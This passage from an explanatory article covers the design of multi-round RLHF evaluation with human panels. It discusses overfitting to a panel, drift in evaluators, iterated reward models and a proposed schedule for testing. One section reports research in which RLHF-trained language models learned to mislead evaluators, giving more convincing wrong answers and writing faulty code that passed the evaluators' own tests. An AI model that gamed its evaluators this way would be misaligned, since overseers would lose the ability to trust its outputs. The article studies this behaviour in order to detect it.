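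Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a real competition on predicting the quality of photographs, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result is better evidence that the method does no harm than that it helps. They suggest that reusing test data often causes less trouble than theory allows because analysts who use it only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are, in effect, already following the Ladder.

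A company can apply the same rule to a panel if it calculates the standard error across evaluators. Suppose five evaluators' win rates for a new version are 12, 8, 4, 3 and −2 points higher than for the best version so far. The average gain is 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, so the new version passes. This test is lenient, because with five evaluators, a version that is no better than the best so far would pass about 19% of the time.

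The competition scores every submission against the same stored answers, but an evaluator has to read each new version's drafts and may have become stricter since judging the previous best version. The company should therefore show both versions to the same people in the same session instead of comparing the new score with an old one.

Telling the developers only whether a version passed gives further protection. Dwork and colleagues show that $k$ yes-or-no answers can lead an analyst to at most $2^k$ next steps, which limits how far the analysis can adapt to the data. If the company reacts to every pass or fail over four rounds, it could test any of $1+2+4+8 = 15$ versions. If it stops at the first failure, only four versions are possible, and the check group's tastes have not shaped any of them. This argument works for a group of any size, although each decision is still unreliable when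 the group is small.

### Faults that evaluators do not notice

The panel errors described so far have been matters of taste, but repeated training can also teach a policy to make mistakes that people don't notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on tasks with known answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Thirty-five evaluators then judged whether the answers were correct, with three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run tests.

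The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward's correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators' own judgments (0.63).

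| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's wrong answers had become more convincing. The trained models generally defended wrong answers more coherently and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests.

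Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the models' training, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less, which points to the flawed reward as the cause. The effect may differ in size for current systems, which are far stronger than these models, and for evaluators with more time.

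The people who approved the wrong answers had not supplied the training rewards, so the models had learned to exploit weaknesses that many people share rather than overfitting to one panel. A fresh panel would probably have approved the same answers, so replacing the evaluators each round would not have solved the problem.

The company needs to check some outputs without relying on the panel. For example, it could pay a lawyer to check the legal claims in a sample of letters, with no time limit. It can then track how often the panel approves letters that the lawyer rejects. To detect a rise as large as the one from 41% to 65%, it would need about 67 faulty letters before training and another 67 afterwards.

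### When the evaluators change

Evaluators who stay for several rounds may tire, get better at the work or grow used to the assistant's style. Suppose the newspaper editors prefer the new assistant to a fixed older version 60% of the time in the first round and 70% in the fourth. Either the assistant improved or the editors came to like its style, and the win rates alone can't show which.

The company can separate these explanations by saving some pairs of drafts from the first round and showing them to the editors again later. The drafts stay the same, so any consistent change in the choices comes from the editors. If they chose the curter draft in 55% of the saved pairs at first and 65% in the fourth round, their log-odds of choosing it have risen by 0.42. If the same shift affects their judgment of the assistant, their 70% preference in the fourth round corresponds to about 61% by their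 original standard, and almost all of the apparent improvement disappears.

People also change their answers in no consistent direction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68% of their choices after three days. If the other 32% change at random in both directions, and five people each judge 40 saved pairs, the measured change has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The panel would probably detect a 10-point shift but not a 5-point one.

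Different kinds of change call for different checks:

| Change | What to compare | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Repeated items early and late in a session | Less consistent choices and shorter reading times late in the session |
| Practice | Unseen items with known answers, in each round | Fewer mistakes as the rounds go on |
| Growing used to a style | Saved pairs, judged by old and new evaluators | Old evaluators shift towards the style and new ones do not |

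Wen and colleagues similarly checked whether people had judged the trained models' outputs less carefully. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a drop in effort did not explain their extra mistakes. The researchers also showed each evaluator a question only once, because people might judge it better the second time.

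An evaluator who has learned through practice to spot invented legal threats may be more useful than a newcomer, even though their standards have changed. Growing used to a style is more harmful when most customers will use the assistant only once or twice.

### Four rounds with a simulated evaluator

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the effect of repeating RLHF with the same evaluator. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human evaluators, labelling pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, optimised a small policy against it, and used the large model to score the policy's answers to 2,000 new instructions.

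Repeating the cycle reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, heavy optimisation drove the true score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even when the policy had drifted equally far from its starting model. Gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, this meant training on 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, which probably explains most of the advantage. When Wolf and colleagues mixed labels from every round but kept the total at 1,000, the results were only slightly better than with the latest labels alone. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the labels, though the gap was smaller with larger models.

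Starting each round from the original supervised model was the most reliable approach. Policies that started from the previous round's policy often failed to recover once they had overoptimised. Policies that started partway between the two improved steadily but did not catch up within four rounds.

These experiments can't show panel overfitting, because one model again stood in for both the panel and the target population. With the five newspaper editors as the panel, the same process would fit the reward model more closely to their house style each round, and the measured score would rise while the public became less satisfied.

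A better simulation would use artificial evaluators with different tastes, training on a few and testing on the rest. Dubois and colleagues had already built 13 artificial evaluators for the software that Wolf and colleagues used, but the evaluators' tastes would first need to differ as much as people's do.

#### How a bias builds up over rounds

The choice of starting point matters even more when the panel has a bias. If every round starts from the last policy and penalises drift only from there, the exact solution of the training objective gives

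$$\pi_k \propto \pi_{k-1}\,e^{r_k/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{(r_1 + \dots + r_k)/\beta},$$

where $r_k$ is the reward model used in round $k$. Any bias that appears in every round adds up. In the earlier length example, one round of training on five people's labels typically changed the odds of a long draft over a short one by a factor of six. After four rounds, the typical factors would be:

| Evaluators | Labels used in each round | Starting point | Change in odds (factor) |
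|---|---|---|---|
| The same five | Latest | Last policy | 1,300 |
| Five new people each round | Latest | Last policy | 37 |
| The same five | All so far | Original model | 6 |
| Five new people each round | All so far | Original model | 2.5 |

With new people, the biases partly cancel, and with pooled labels the last reward model learns from 20 people instead of five. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, so the largest factors are unrealistic, but the order of the four methods should hold. A drawback of starting again from the original model is that the policy can build on gains from earlier rounds only through the labels.

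### A schedule for several rounds

Suppose a company has 60 evaluators drawn at random from its target population and plans at most four rounds. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before training starts, assign 20 people at random to training, 20 to a check group and 20 to a final panel.
2. In each round, have five new people from the training group label the current assistant's drafts. Show them some saved pairs from earlier rounds as well, and ask a few former evaluators to judge those pairs again.
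3. Train a new reward model on all the labels collected so far, and start the policy from the original supervised model.
4. Choose settings using only the training group, then show one version to the check group alongside the last version that passed.
5. Continue only if the check group prefers the new version by more than one standard error, calculated across people. Tell the developers only whether it passed.
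6. At the first failure, or after the fourth round, give the last version that passed to the final panel.

Using 20 training evaluators instead of the same five adds \$1,500 if each new person costs \$100 to recruit and train. The evaluators also change between rounds, so the company needs the saved pairs to tell a change in the evaluators from a change in the assistant.

With 20 people in the check group and individual rates that vary by 10 points, one standard error is about 2.2 points. A version that the public prefers 55% of the time would pass about nine times in ten, and one that it prefers 52% of the time would pass slightly less than half the time. A version with no real advantage would pass about one time in six, which usually leads only to an unnecessary round. The results from Wolf and colleagues make three or four rounds a reasonable plan, but they come from small models and a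 single evaluator, so they can't show where a real panel's gains will end.

The final panel should compare the chosen version with the assistant that customers already use. With 20 people, the 95% interval is about 4.7 points either way. The company can publish the panel's result even if the last training group reported a much larger gain. If the developers use a disappointing result to improve the assistant, those 20 people become part of the training process, and the next final test needs new people.
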